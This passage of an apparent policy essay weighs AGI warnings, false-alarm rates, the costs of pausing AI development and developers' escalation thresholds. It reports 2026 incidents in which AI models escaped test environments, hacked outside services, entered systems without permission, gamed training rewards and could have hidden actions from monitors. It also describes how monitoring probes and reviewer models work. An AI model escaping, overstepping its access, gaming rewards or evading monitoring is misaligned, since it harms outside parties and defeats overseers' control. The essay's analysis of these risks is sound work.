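- September 2023: Altman announced that AGI had been "achieved internally", perhaps as a joke, and took it back within hours, according to Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*.
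- October 2023: Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, argued that language models were already general in five ways: in their topics, tasks, types of input and output, languages, and ability to learn from instructions in a prompt. Marcus rejected this claim as well.
- December 2024: Vahid Kazemi, an OpenAI employee, gave his opinion that the company had achieved AGI and that its o1 model made this clearer. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Employee Says They’ve “Already Achieved AGI”*, notes his concession that it was not better than any human at any task.
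- April 2025: The economist Tyler Cowen called OpenAI's o3 model AGI in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025). He dismissed benchmarks and invited readers to ask it lots of questions. Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy*, called the argument "half-assed".
- January 2026: The investment firm Sequoia Capital declared that AGI had arrived and gave coding agents as its first example, in Sequoia Capital's *2026*. It conceded that a definition was elusive.
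- February 2026: Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, argued that current language models were AGI by reasonable standards. A critic replied that they were wrong to treat human minds and engineered systems as comparable black boxes.
- March 2026: Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved. Fridman had defined it as an AI able to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Few AI researchers accept that definition, according to Kahn.
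- September 2026: Huang and Greg Brockman made their disputed claims about GPT-6 Astra.
- November 2026: Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived, two days after an Anthropic mathematician announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Musk named no model and gave no specific evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun answered by pointing to the lack of fully self-driving cars.

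The quality of the evidence varies widely. Lemoine's claim was about sentience, and a system might have either sentience or general intelligence without the other. Miles Brundage of OpenAI said at the time that people were prone to confuse consciousness with intelligence. Chen and colleagues made a much more careful case. As Johnson explains in an article for their university, they looked for increasingly demanding evidence, as people do when judging one another. Their lowest tier required basic literacy and adequate conversation, and the next required results such as gold-medal performance in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving. They thought the leading models met both. The highest tier required revolutionary scientific discoveries, which they did not consider necessary for general intelligence because few people make any.

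Strong benchmark results did not always lead to a claim of AGI. In December 2024, o3 did so well on ARC-AGI, a test of learning new skills, that some observers asked whether it was AGI. François Chollet, who created the test, said it was not, because it still failed a fair number of simple tasks (Goldman, 2024, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'*). One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* first defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. By that standard, it judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI, because the model still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

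Even if all eleven dated claims were false alarms, they would not give an error rate, because nobody recorded the occasions on which people looked at a new model and made no claim. The claims fall in 11 of the 54 months from June 2022 to November 2026, so the rate would be 20% if counted by month. Counted by day, over roughly 1,600 days, it would be 0.7%. There is no reason to prefer either figure as the false-positive rate. The list is also selective, because the news covers claims by famous executives but usually not similar ones by anonymous engineers.

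Scoring the claims also requires choosing a definition of AGI first. Chen and colleagues might count some of them as correct. An instrument would apply one threshold to every model, but these claimants used different definitions or none. Many also had something to gain. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. TechSpot (2026) wrote that both of Huang's declarations that year sounded like attempts to sell chips. People have often announced AGI on weak or disputed evidence, but their record doesn't show how often a probe or a test would do so.

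Financial markets provide a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's announcement. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be a cleaner signal of AGI than share prices. By his rule of thumb, each percentage point of extra economic growth should add about one point to real rates, so growth of 10% would imply rates near 10%. He did not see this after Astra's launch. He also cited a study that found long-term Treasury yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a point around major model releases. But real rates can also give false alarms. They have risen by three to four points since 2021, enough to trigger an alarm set at a three-point rise, and Halperin attributes only some of that increase to spending on AI.

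### Alarms that sound when danger can't be ruled out

AI developers have begun to issue warnings knowing that some may be false positives. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that they were necessary. OpenAI applied the same reasoning to Astra, which led to a confirmation within weeks.

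On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety policy. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and on internal evaluations from the previous few days. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its safety testing, paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and planned to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

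Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence "preliminary". On 1 September, after more evaluations, the company said it believed Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Fortune (2026) describes Astra as the first model OpenAI planned to release at that level.

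"Cannot rule out" sets a lower threshold than "believes". To see how this affects the errors, suppose the scores of safe models follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of dangerous models follow the same curve around an average of 2, and one in ten of the models tested is dangerous.

| Alarm sounds above a score of | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
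|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 71% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 37% |
| 0 | 98% | 50% | 18% |

A developer that wants to miss almost nothing has to choose something like the last row, where more than four in five alarms are false. It can tolerate that rate if an alarm starts an investigation and some temporary restrictions, as OpenAI's did, and if further tests can quickly show whether the alarm was false, which took OpenAI 25 days.

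Astra counts as a correct alarm by OpenAI's own judgement, since OpenAI both ran the first evaluations and announced the confirmation. If its earlier and later tests shared a fault, the later ones might have repeated the same mistake. One confirmed alarm is also weak evidence of how many others would be correct. Some may never be confirmed or refuted, because a developer that has already put safeguards in place has less reason to find out whether it needed them.

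A similar rule for AGI would need a test that could rule AGI out, because otherwise the alarm would sound for every strong model. The search for counterexamples that Morris and colleagues describe might supply such a test. The alarm would sound if an agreed team searched for a fixed time and found no cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. This would give some false alarms because the team might miss a weakness, but people could check any alarm by continuing the search.

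### False alarms in other warning systems

Nuclear warning resembles AGI warning in that the event it is meant to detect has never happened. Every alarm of a nuclear missile attack has therefore been false. In November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack appeared on live screens at NORAD, the North American command that watches for missiles, and at other US command centres. The agreement between the screens was not evidence of an attack, because they all received the same faulty data. Officers recognised the error when they checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. The following June, a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. A US Senate report in 1980 counted about 150 alarms in 18 months that were serious enough for officers to assess as possible attacks, and over 3,700 lesser ones.

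In September 1983, Soviet satellite data indicated that five missiles were on their way from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more missiles, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. Investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov was using a kind of base rate when he considered how likely a five-missile attack was before deciding how far to trust the satellites.

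About 70% of the tornado warnings issued by the US National Weather Service are false alarms, meaning nobody reports a tornado in the warned area. Forecasters give advance warning of around 60% of tornadoes. So about 30% of the warnings are true, which is far better than the 8% in the AGI example. Around 2012, forecasters became more reluctant to warn in doubtful cases. The share of false alarms fell a little, but forecasters also missed more tornadoes.

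False earthquake alerts are less common, but they happen. In January 2018 Japan's system warned the Tokyo region of strong shaking after it mistook two small earthquakes, far apart but almost simultaneous, for a single larger one. In December 2025 the US system, ShakeAlert, warned people in Nevada and California of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake that had not happened. In each case seismologists could quickly identify the error from the records of more instruments.

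| | Nuclear missile attack | Tornado | Earthquake | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases to learn from | No nuclear attack, but many missile tests and space launches | About 1,200 a year in the United States | Many every day | None that people agree on |
| Known signal | Heat from the rocket, radar echoes | Rotation on radar | Seismic waves | None confirmed |
| Independent check | Radar after satellites | Spotters on the ground | Other seismic stations | Further tests, which may share the same faults |
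| When people learn the truth | Within about half an hour | Usually the same day | Within minutes | Possibly never, without an agreed definition |

Missile tests and space launches let military engineers practise detecting real rockets without a war. An AGI alarm can't be tested this way, because nobody can train a harmless AGI to see whether the alarm goes off. The nearest substitute is to repeat Howe's experiments with harder skills in larger models, which would let developers measure the error rates for each skill. They would still have to guess how well those rates applied to general intelligence.

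## What a false alarm would cost, and what a missed one would

An alarm that is wrong eleven times out of twelve can still be worth acting on if the harm prevented by one justified response outweighs the losses from eleven needless ones.

### The rule for responding

Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is true, and *C* the cost of responding to a false one. Let *L* be the net loss that a justified response prevents, meaning the harm people avoid minus what the response costs them. On average, responding is better than doing nothing when

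*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*,

which is the same as

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

In the example of 1,000 checks, about 8.3% of the alarms were true, so there were about 11 false alarms for each true one. To make up for those false alarms, *L* has to be more than 0.917/0.083, or about 11, times *C*. If a needless pause costs $100 million, a justified pause must prevent a net loss of more than $1.1 billion.

A response that costs a tenth as much as another needs to prevent only a tenth as much harm to be equally worthwhile. OpenAI expects its staff to pause a suspicious task if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious security flag is false. This costs far less than pausing a whole training run, but it may also prevent less harm, because pausing one task doesn't stop other copies of the same model.

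If the response might fail, the threatened loss must be larger to justify it. Suppose a share *p* of alarms are true, a true alarm signals a coming loss *D*, and the response prevents that loss with probability *q*. The response costs *C* whether or not the alarm is true, so it is worthwhile when *pqD* > *C*. The table shows how large *D* must be, as a multiple of *C*, for three values of *p* from the previous section's examples.

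| Share of alarms that are true | Response sure to work | Works half the time | Works one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% (two independent tests agree) | 1.6 | 3.2 | 16 |
| 8.3% | 12 | 24 | 120 |
| 0.9% (onset at 1 check in 10,000) | 110 | 220 | 1,100 |

The figure for 8.3% is 12 here and 11 above because *D* is the whole loss, before subtracting the cost of the response.

A laboratory can also respond in stages. Suppose it runs the second test after every alarm, at a hundredth of the cost of a pause, and pauses only if the two tests agree. Over the 1,000 checks, it would run about 11 extra tests and pause about 1.3 times on average, instead of about 11 times. Responding to alarms would then be worthwhile if the loss from a missed onset were more than about 1.8 times the cost of a pause, instead of 12 times. But the second test would wrongly clear one real onset in ten. The laboratory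 would do better to pause at the first alarm if the second test took longer than the lead time, or if the loss were more than about 105 times the cost of a pause, because the extra misses would then outweigh the savings.

### What it cost to stop in 2026

The closest observed cases are the stoppages at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. They followed safety incidents or safety tests rather than AGI alarms, so they show roughly what is lost when work stops, but not how often people would stop it needlessly.

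In the best-known incident, in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on the latest models it planned to release.

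| Developer | What stopped | Reason | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Training of Claude Mythos Preview, which went back to an earlier checkpoint | The model was gaming its rewards | Three days of training lost |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to the environments used in training | Faults appeared faster than staff could fix them | About a month |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra's cyber abilities | Two weeks |
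| OpenAI, summer | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Claude models had entered real computer systems without permission | Several weeks for the training environments, with some still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days |
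| OpenAI, by early October | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety concerns | Release dropped |

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after its September pause and disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Reports differ slightly on when the pause began. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the decision to Friday 25 September, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. But OpenAI later said the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so it would have begun on about 20 September. The company expects to have to pause again as other problems emerge.

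Neither company says in its published accounts how much money these stoppages cost. OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays" to its frontier research, but gave no figure. It estimated that the new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. The monitoring uses this computing power even when nothing goes wrong. Probes alone would need far less, but OpenAI's system also passes suspicious cases to increasingly powerful automated investigators.

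Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a drive to strengthen security that began in early April, before the summer's incidents. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual projects by early summer.

The cost of pausing a training run depends on how many of its chips can do other work. As a rough example, suppose a laboratory pays $20 million a day for the chips behind its largest training runs. If all of them sat idle for 11 days, the laboratory would waste $220 million. If other work could use three-quarters of them, it would waste $55 million. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations while it held back its largest run, so some of its chips probably stayed in use.

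The laboratories also did useful work during these stoppages. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software, which the company reported to the maintainers. One flaw, in the widely used compression tool Brotli, could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. During its April freeze, Anthropic found problems in over 10% of its training environments. A laboratory that stopped for a false AGI alarm could do similar work, which would reduce *C*.

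The same record gives less reason to think a response would work. OpenAI had strengthened the isolation of its systems in August, yet a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet in September. In October METR and Redwood Research reported several other weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

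A pause over AGI could also last much longer than one after a break-out. After a break-out, OpenAI could set conditions for restarting, such as finding and closing the gap. A laboratory that paused because its model might be AGI would need to show that the model was not AGI, or that it was safe even if it was. People who disagree about the definition of AGI may never agree on whether the model meets it. At $20 million a day, the pause would cost $7.3 billion in its first year if all the chips stood idle.

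### Costs outside the laboratory

Most of the harm from a long pause might fall on other people. Chan, Winter and colleagues think that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other benefits years or decades sooner. If a treatment would save 1,000 lives a day, each day of delay means 1,000 more deaths, and *C* should include those deaths as well as the price of idle chips. But a pause in training need not delay a treatment by the same amount, because clinical trials and manufacturing might take most of the time, and researchers could keep using existing models.

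The precautions a developer takes after an alarm can also burden users, whether the alarm is true or false. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned users that its extra safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

The laboratory might also lose ground to rivals. President Trump gave this reason in September for not slowing down, telling reporters that people who wanted the US to brake wanted to stop its progress because it was well ahead of China. If a rival keeps working, an 11-day pause shortens the laboratory's lead by 11 days. That is a small loss at today's pace, but if automated research had made progress ten times as fast, the rival could make nearly four months' worth of today's progress in that time. So a pause would set the laboratory back most in the conditions that would also make an AGI alarm more believable. If all the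 leading laboratories paused together, they would mostly avoid this loss.

It isn't even clear that investors would punish a company for pausing. They might value it less because of the lost time, or more because they took the pause as evidence that its next model was extremely powerful. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both moving towards selling shares to the public, so neither yet had a public share price that could show investors' reaction.

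The most dangerous consequence of a false alarm may be the misuse of emergency powers. A government that believed AGI had arrived might take control of a laboratory's models, restrict who could use them, or ban competing research. If it kept those powers after the alarm proved false, the damage would outlast the pause. Sarma and colleagues argue that hasty regulation can also favour large companies that can afford to comply, hinder open-source developers and leave power with a few laboratories.

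Another state might also react. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that if one country seemed likely to gain a decisive military lead through AI, its rivals could threaten or take preemptive action. A leaked false alarm could create that fear even if no AGI existed. Nobody can estimate this risk from the pauses of 2026, because they were short, voluntary and confined to single companies.

### Whether people stop listening

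A false alarm may also make people less likely to respond to the next one. In the running example, about ten false alarms would come before the real onset. If each made people 1% less likely to respond than before, their likelihood of responding would fall to 90% of its original level. A 5% reduction each time would bring it down to 60%, and a 10% reduction to 35%.

Research on tornadoes gives some idea of how large this effect is, but the results conflict. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, after allowing for other differences, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The study also found that false alarms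 mattered about as much as lead time. Forecasters who detected more tornadoes by issuing more false warnings might therefore not save lives.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. The actual share of false warnings in a county did not predict whether people took shelter. Most people had little idea what that share was and thought warnings were more accurate than they were. *Crying Wolf* (Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, 1998) studied South Carolina residents who received evacuation orders for two hurricanes in 1996, both of which came ashore in North Carolina instead. The false alarm over the first had little influence on whether people left for the second.

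Simmons and Sutter counted real casualties, but an area with many false warnings might also differ in ways they did not measure. The surveys asked people directly, but people don't always do what they say. Tornado warnings are also very different from an AGI alarm. Sheltering from a tornado takes minutes, and the people who do it have usually seen what tornadoes can do. An AGI alarm would go to a small group of executives and officials, who would remember each false alarm and the losses it caused.

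Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags from automated monitors as false positives, which left faulty environments in training for longer. The company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to judge every flag. Earlier false flags may have made the reviewers sceptical, but Anthropic does not report whether they did, and a heavy workload may explain the mistakes just as well. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing flags and trying to make the monitors more precise.

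Trust also depends on why people think a warning is being given. In September 2026 GZERO Media, which covers international politics, argued that AI companies benefit from presenting their models as all-powerful. It said OpenAI and Anthropic were spending large sums, some of them borrowed, and wanted to build excitement before selling shares. It also argued that their leaders exaggerated, sometimes deliberately and sometimes without realising it, even though some of the risks were real.

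One answer is that a company which only wanted publicity would not hold back its products. OpenAI's pauses delayed its work, and Anthropic admitted in its account of the summer's incidents that its testing had failed, which made it look bad. But GZERO Media also argued that a slower pace would suit the companies, because they were having trouble financing and building enough data centres. If that is right, a pause is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems. Evidence from outside the companies is more convincing. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, itself reported one of the incidents involving Claude, so that warning did not depend on Anthropic's motives.

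Even if the charge is unfair, it could weaken an alarm. If officials believe that a laboratory would claim to have built AGI before a share sale whether or not it had, they learn nothing from the claim and have no reason to act on it.

### How large the loss from a missed alarm could be

Chan, Winter and colleagues give three reasons to expect a very large loss if AI improved much faster than society could adapt. First, threats could develop faster than defenses. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to make and distribute vaccines and give them to one person at a time. Second, people could lose the opportunities and skills they need to oversee AI research. A misaligned system might then corrupt its successors or escape its operators' control, which at worst could lead to human extinction. Third, a government or company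 with the most capable systems might overpower the institutions that keep it in check.

GZERO Media reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade at around 10%.

GZERO Media itself considers this speculative and describes the argument for how AI would destroy the world as vague. When pressed for details, Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had resigned from Anthropic over the danger, mentioned a new virus or hackers taking down critical infrastructure. GZERO Media accepts that such events could kill people, but calls them crises, not the end of civilisation. It also cites earlier panics over printing, radio and television. That history is a reason for caution about alarming claims in general, but it is little help in judging any particular claim about AI, since none of those technologies could act on its own.

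Chan, Winter and colleagues agree that the effects are uncertain. AI could surpass people in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it surpassed them in general, which would give society time to respond. Even AI that surpassed people at everything might not greatly speed up technological progress, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. AI could also speed up safety research, and if many groups had similar systems, none could easily dominate the others.

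The incidents of 2026 show that a laboratory can miss real warnings. Anthropic wrote that its testing before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as that summer's incidents did. Claude models entered real computer systems, but nobody has reported a loss on anything like the scale that Chan, Winter and colleagues fear. The incidents make it more plausible that a laboratory would miss the signs of AGI, but they don't show how bad the consequences would be.

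*L* is also smaller than the whole loss, because it counts only what the response prevents. If a laboratory paused for two weeks before AGI and then continued as before, the same disaster would arrive two weeks later and *L* would be close to zero. *L* would be large only if people used the time to change the outcome, such as by securing the model or finding and correcting a dangerous goal.

### The argument from asymmetric costs

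Sarma and colleagues discuss a common argument that governments should prepare for AGI to arrive soon because preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. If AGI arrived in the early 2030s and nobody was ready, dangerous abilities could spread without safeguards. If governments prepared but AGI didn't arrive until 2050, they would have paid early for testing facilities, skilled staff and monitoring that would be useful anyway.

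Sarma and colleagues also give the case against precaution. Money spent on speculative dangers can't be spent on present ones. Poor regulation may discourage research, and nobody can count the discoveries that are never made as a result. These harms are easy to underrate because they are spread over many people and arrive late, while a disaster is vivid and people can see who failed to prevent it. They warn that the argument from asymmetric costs, taken to extremes, could justify almost any amount of spending on precaution.

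Suppose a true alarm means that human extinction is coming unless people respond. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, roughly the value that US agencies use in deciding on safety rules, then *L* is $80 quadrillion. Under the decision rule, a pause that cost $100 million would be worthwhile if the alarm had more than one chance in 800 million of being true. Even if a pause after a true alarm lowered the chance of extinction by only one in 10,000, *L* would be $8 trillion, or 80,000 times *C*.

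In the running example, the chance that onset is coming is still about 1 in 9,900 after a check with no alarm, because the alarm misses one onset in ten. If *L* is more than about 9,900 times *C*, the laboratory should therefore pause whether or not the alarm sounds. The alarm can change the decision only if *L* is between about 11 and 9,900 times *C*. For a pause that costs $100 million, that range is about $1.1 billion to $990 billion.

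Some people accept that conclusion, including Yudkowsky and Soares, who want an international halt to the development of more powerful AI without waiting for an alarm. Their position is consistent, but *C* then includes every benefit that people would forgo for as long as the halt lasted, not just during one pause. Those losses could also run to trillions of dollars and many lives.

The response might carry an extreme risk of its own. Suppose that a needless halt has one chance in ten of causing a disaster as large as the one it is meant to prevent, perhaps by provoking a war or by handing the lead to a more careless developer. Then *C* is at least a tenth of *L*, and responding is worthwhile only if the alarm has more than a 9.1% chance of being true. An alarm with an 8.3% chance would not justify a halt, however large *L* is. If the chance of such a disaster is one in 100, the threshold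 falls to about 1% and the same alarm does justify a halt. The decision therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the response is, and people know even less about that than about the danger of AGI.

Lost trust limits the argument in a similar way. Suppose each needless response lowers the chance that people will respond to the real alarm by δ. A needless response then costs *C* + δ*L*, and responding pays when

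*pL* > (1 − *p*)(*C* + δ*L*).

With *p* at 8.3%, *L* has to be about 12 times *C* if δ is one percentage point, and about 25 times *C* if δ is five. If δ is above about nine points, no value of *L* is large enough, because the false alarms would use up people's willingness to respond before the real one came, and the harm from that grows with *L*.

Philosophers have a more general worry about extreme stakes. In Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger promises his victim a reward in exchange for his wallet. However little the victim believes him, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. One reply is to limit how much any outcome can count, and another is to ignore very small probabilities. Hayden Wilkinson (2022) argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* that rejecting this kind of reasoning leads to conclusions at least as hard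 to accept.

A policy of ignoring tiny probabilities would rule out a pause over a 1 in 800 million chance, but not a response to an alarm with an 8.3% (about 1 in 12) chance of being true. People regularly take precautions against smaller risks than that, and doing so here doesn't require believing that the loss would be infinite.

Sarma and colleagues recommend measures that are useful whether AGI comes soon, late or in an unexpected form, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to evaluate AI systems. On security, they do accept that a missed alarm is worse than a false one, because they think being surprised by a dangerous ability would do much more harm than building testing facilities too early. That supports spending on sensors and on quick, reversible responses. It gives much less support to a long halt based on a single alarm, since the losses from a long halt are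 large and hard to recover if the alarm is false.

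## What developers and governments would do with a warning

A quick, reversible response still needs someone who hears the warning in time and has the authority to act. Suppose an engineer sees a new checkpoint pass eight of ten agreed tests overnight. The model has harmed nobody and has not tried to escape. Someone would have to report the result up through the company before anyone could stop the training run, and someone would have to report it outside the company before a government could act.

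### From the monitor to the chief executive

OpenAI has described the first steps. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI uses probes to detect suspicious patterns in a model's activations during every frontier reinforcement learning run and evaluation. Other models then review the model's reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents read the full transcript to decide whether a person needs to step in.

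This chain works in minutes, but OpenAI built it to catch misbehaviour. A model could become generally intelligent while doing exactly what its trainers asked, and a security responder who found that it hadn't broken out would have good reason to close the alert. A warning of AGI would more likely come from the staff who measure capabilities, and it would go through a slower process.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes one such process. In the version that took effect on 8 July, the company's experts assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development. After deciding, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. The report needs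 approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems pose much of the risk anyway.

The policy also gives Anthropic 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. But it sets no deadline for getting from the first odd reading to that determination, and a warning could easily stall before the 30 days begin.

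Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, and top management makes the final decision. So at both companies, the people who can stop a training run are also responsible for the company's revenue.

### Thresholds for AI that improves AI

None of the three leading developers has a threshold for AGI itself. The closest equivalent is a threshold for AI that automates or greatly accelerates AI research.

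| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | July 2026 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
| Threshold | AI could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost, or has substantially accelerated AI progress |
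| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Top management, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Internal safety councils |
| Response | Stronger security, logging and monitoring, with a delay only in certain conditions | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | A review of the safety case before a launch or large-scale internal use |

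Google DeepMind also aims to inform governments if a model reaches one of its critical levels and poses a serious risk that the company has not dealt with. It sets no deadline for doing so.

Anthropic's threshold for accelerated AI progress is double the usual pace, while OpenAI's is five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would make progress that would have taken 15 months at the 2024 pace before it reached its threshold.

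*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on an online forum, argues that both of OpenAI's indicators come too late. It proposes a halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two working months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference. If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it would reach that threshold in about September 2027. This trigger is much more concrete than OpenAI's, but METR can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so nobody can currently tell when a model has crossed it.

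Anthropic has had to revise its threshold repeatedly. In the wording that Chan, Padarath and colleagues quoted in March 2026, it compared the pace of progress with the pace from 2018 to 2024. In the July version, it uses the fastest progress it has observed sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. METR's comparison with March 2024 to October 2025 is therefore more relevant to the threshold than it would have been under the old wording, provided AI contributed little to research in that period.

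Under the July version, Anthropic would not count the threshold as met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other causes slowed it by as much, leaving overall progress constant. The company wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and it admits in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

OpenAI has already had to apply its highest threshold, "Critical", though for cyberattacks and not for self-improvement. At that level, its framework required it to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported in July that experts suspected the models behind the Hugging Face attack had reached that level. OpenAI later classified a different model, Astra, as Critical and began releasing it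 two days after announcing the classification.

That may have been consistent with the rule, because the company had first paused some of its training and strengthened its safeguards. But OpenAI itself decided that the model had crossed the line and that its precautions were good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had noted that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. In August OpenAI began rewriting the framework again because its models were approaching or reaching those levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

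### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

In the first version of its policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

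Anthropic dropped the general promise in February 2026, arguing that the total risk depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stopped while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

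The policy now commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it comes to believe that it has lost its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

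Suppose instead that Anthropic gets the warning while a rival with weaker safeguards is three months behind. Neither commitment would apply, so Anthropic would be free to continue. Yet the first AGI may well be built during a close race like this one. Anthropic would also have trouble telling whether it was in such a race, because rivals keep their newest models secret.

The person who led the rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post accepts that Anthropic was at fault for how easily people could get the impression that it had committed to pausing unilaterally. It also argues that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

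Anthropic still writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay, and reports that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. A company can therefore choose caution without a binding rule, but the staff who raise the next warning can't count on it making the same choice.

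### Outside evaluators

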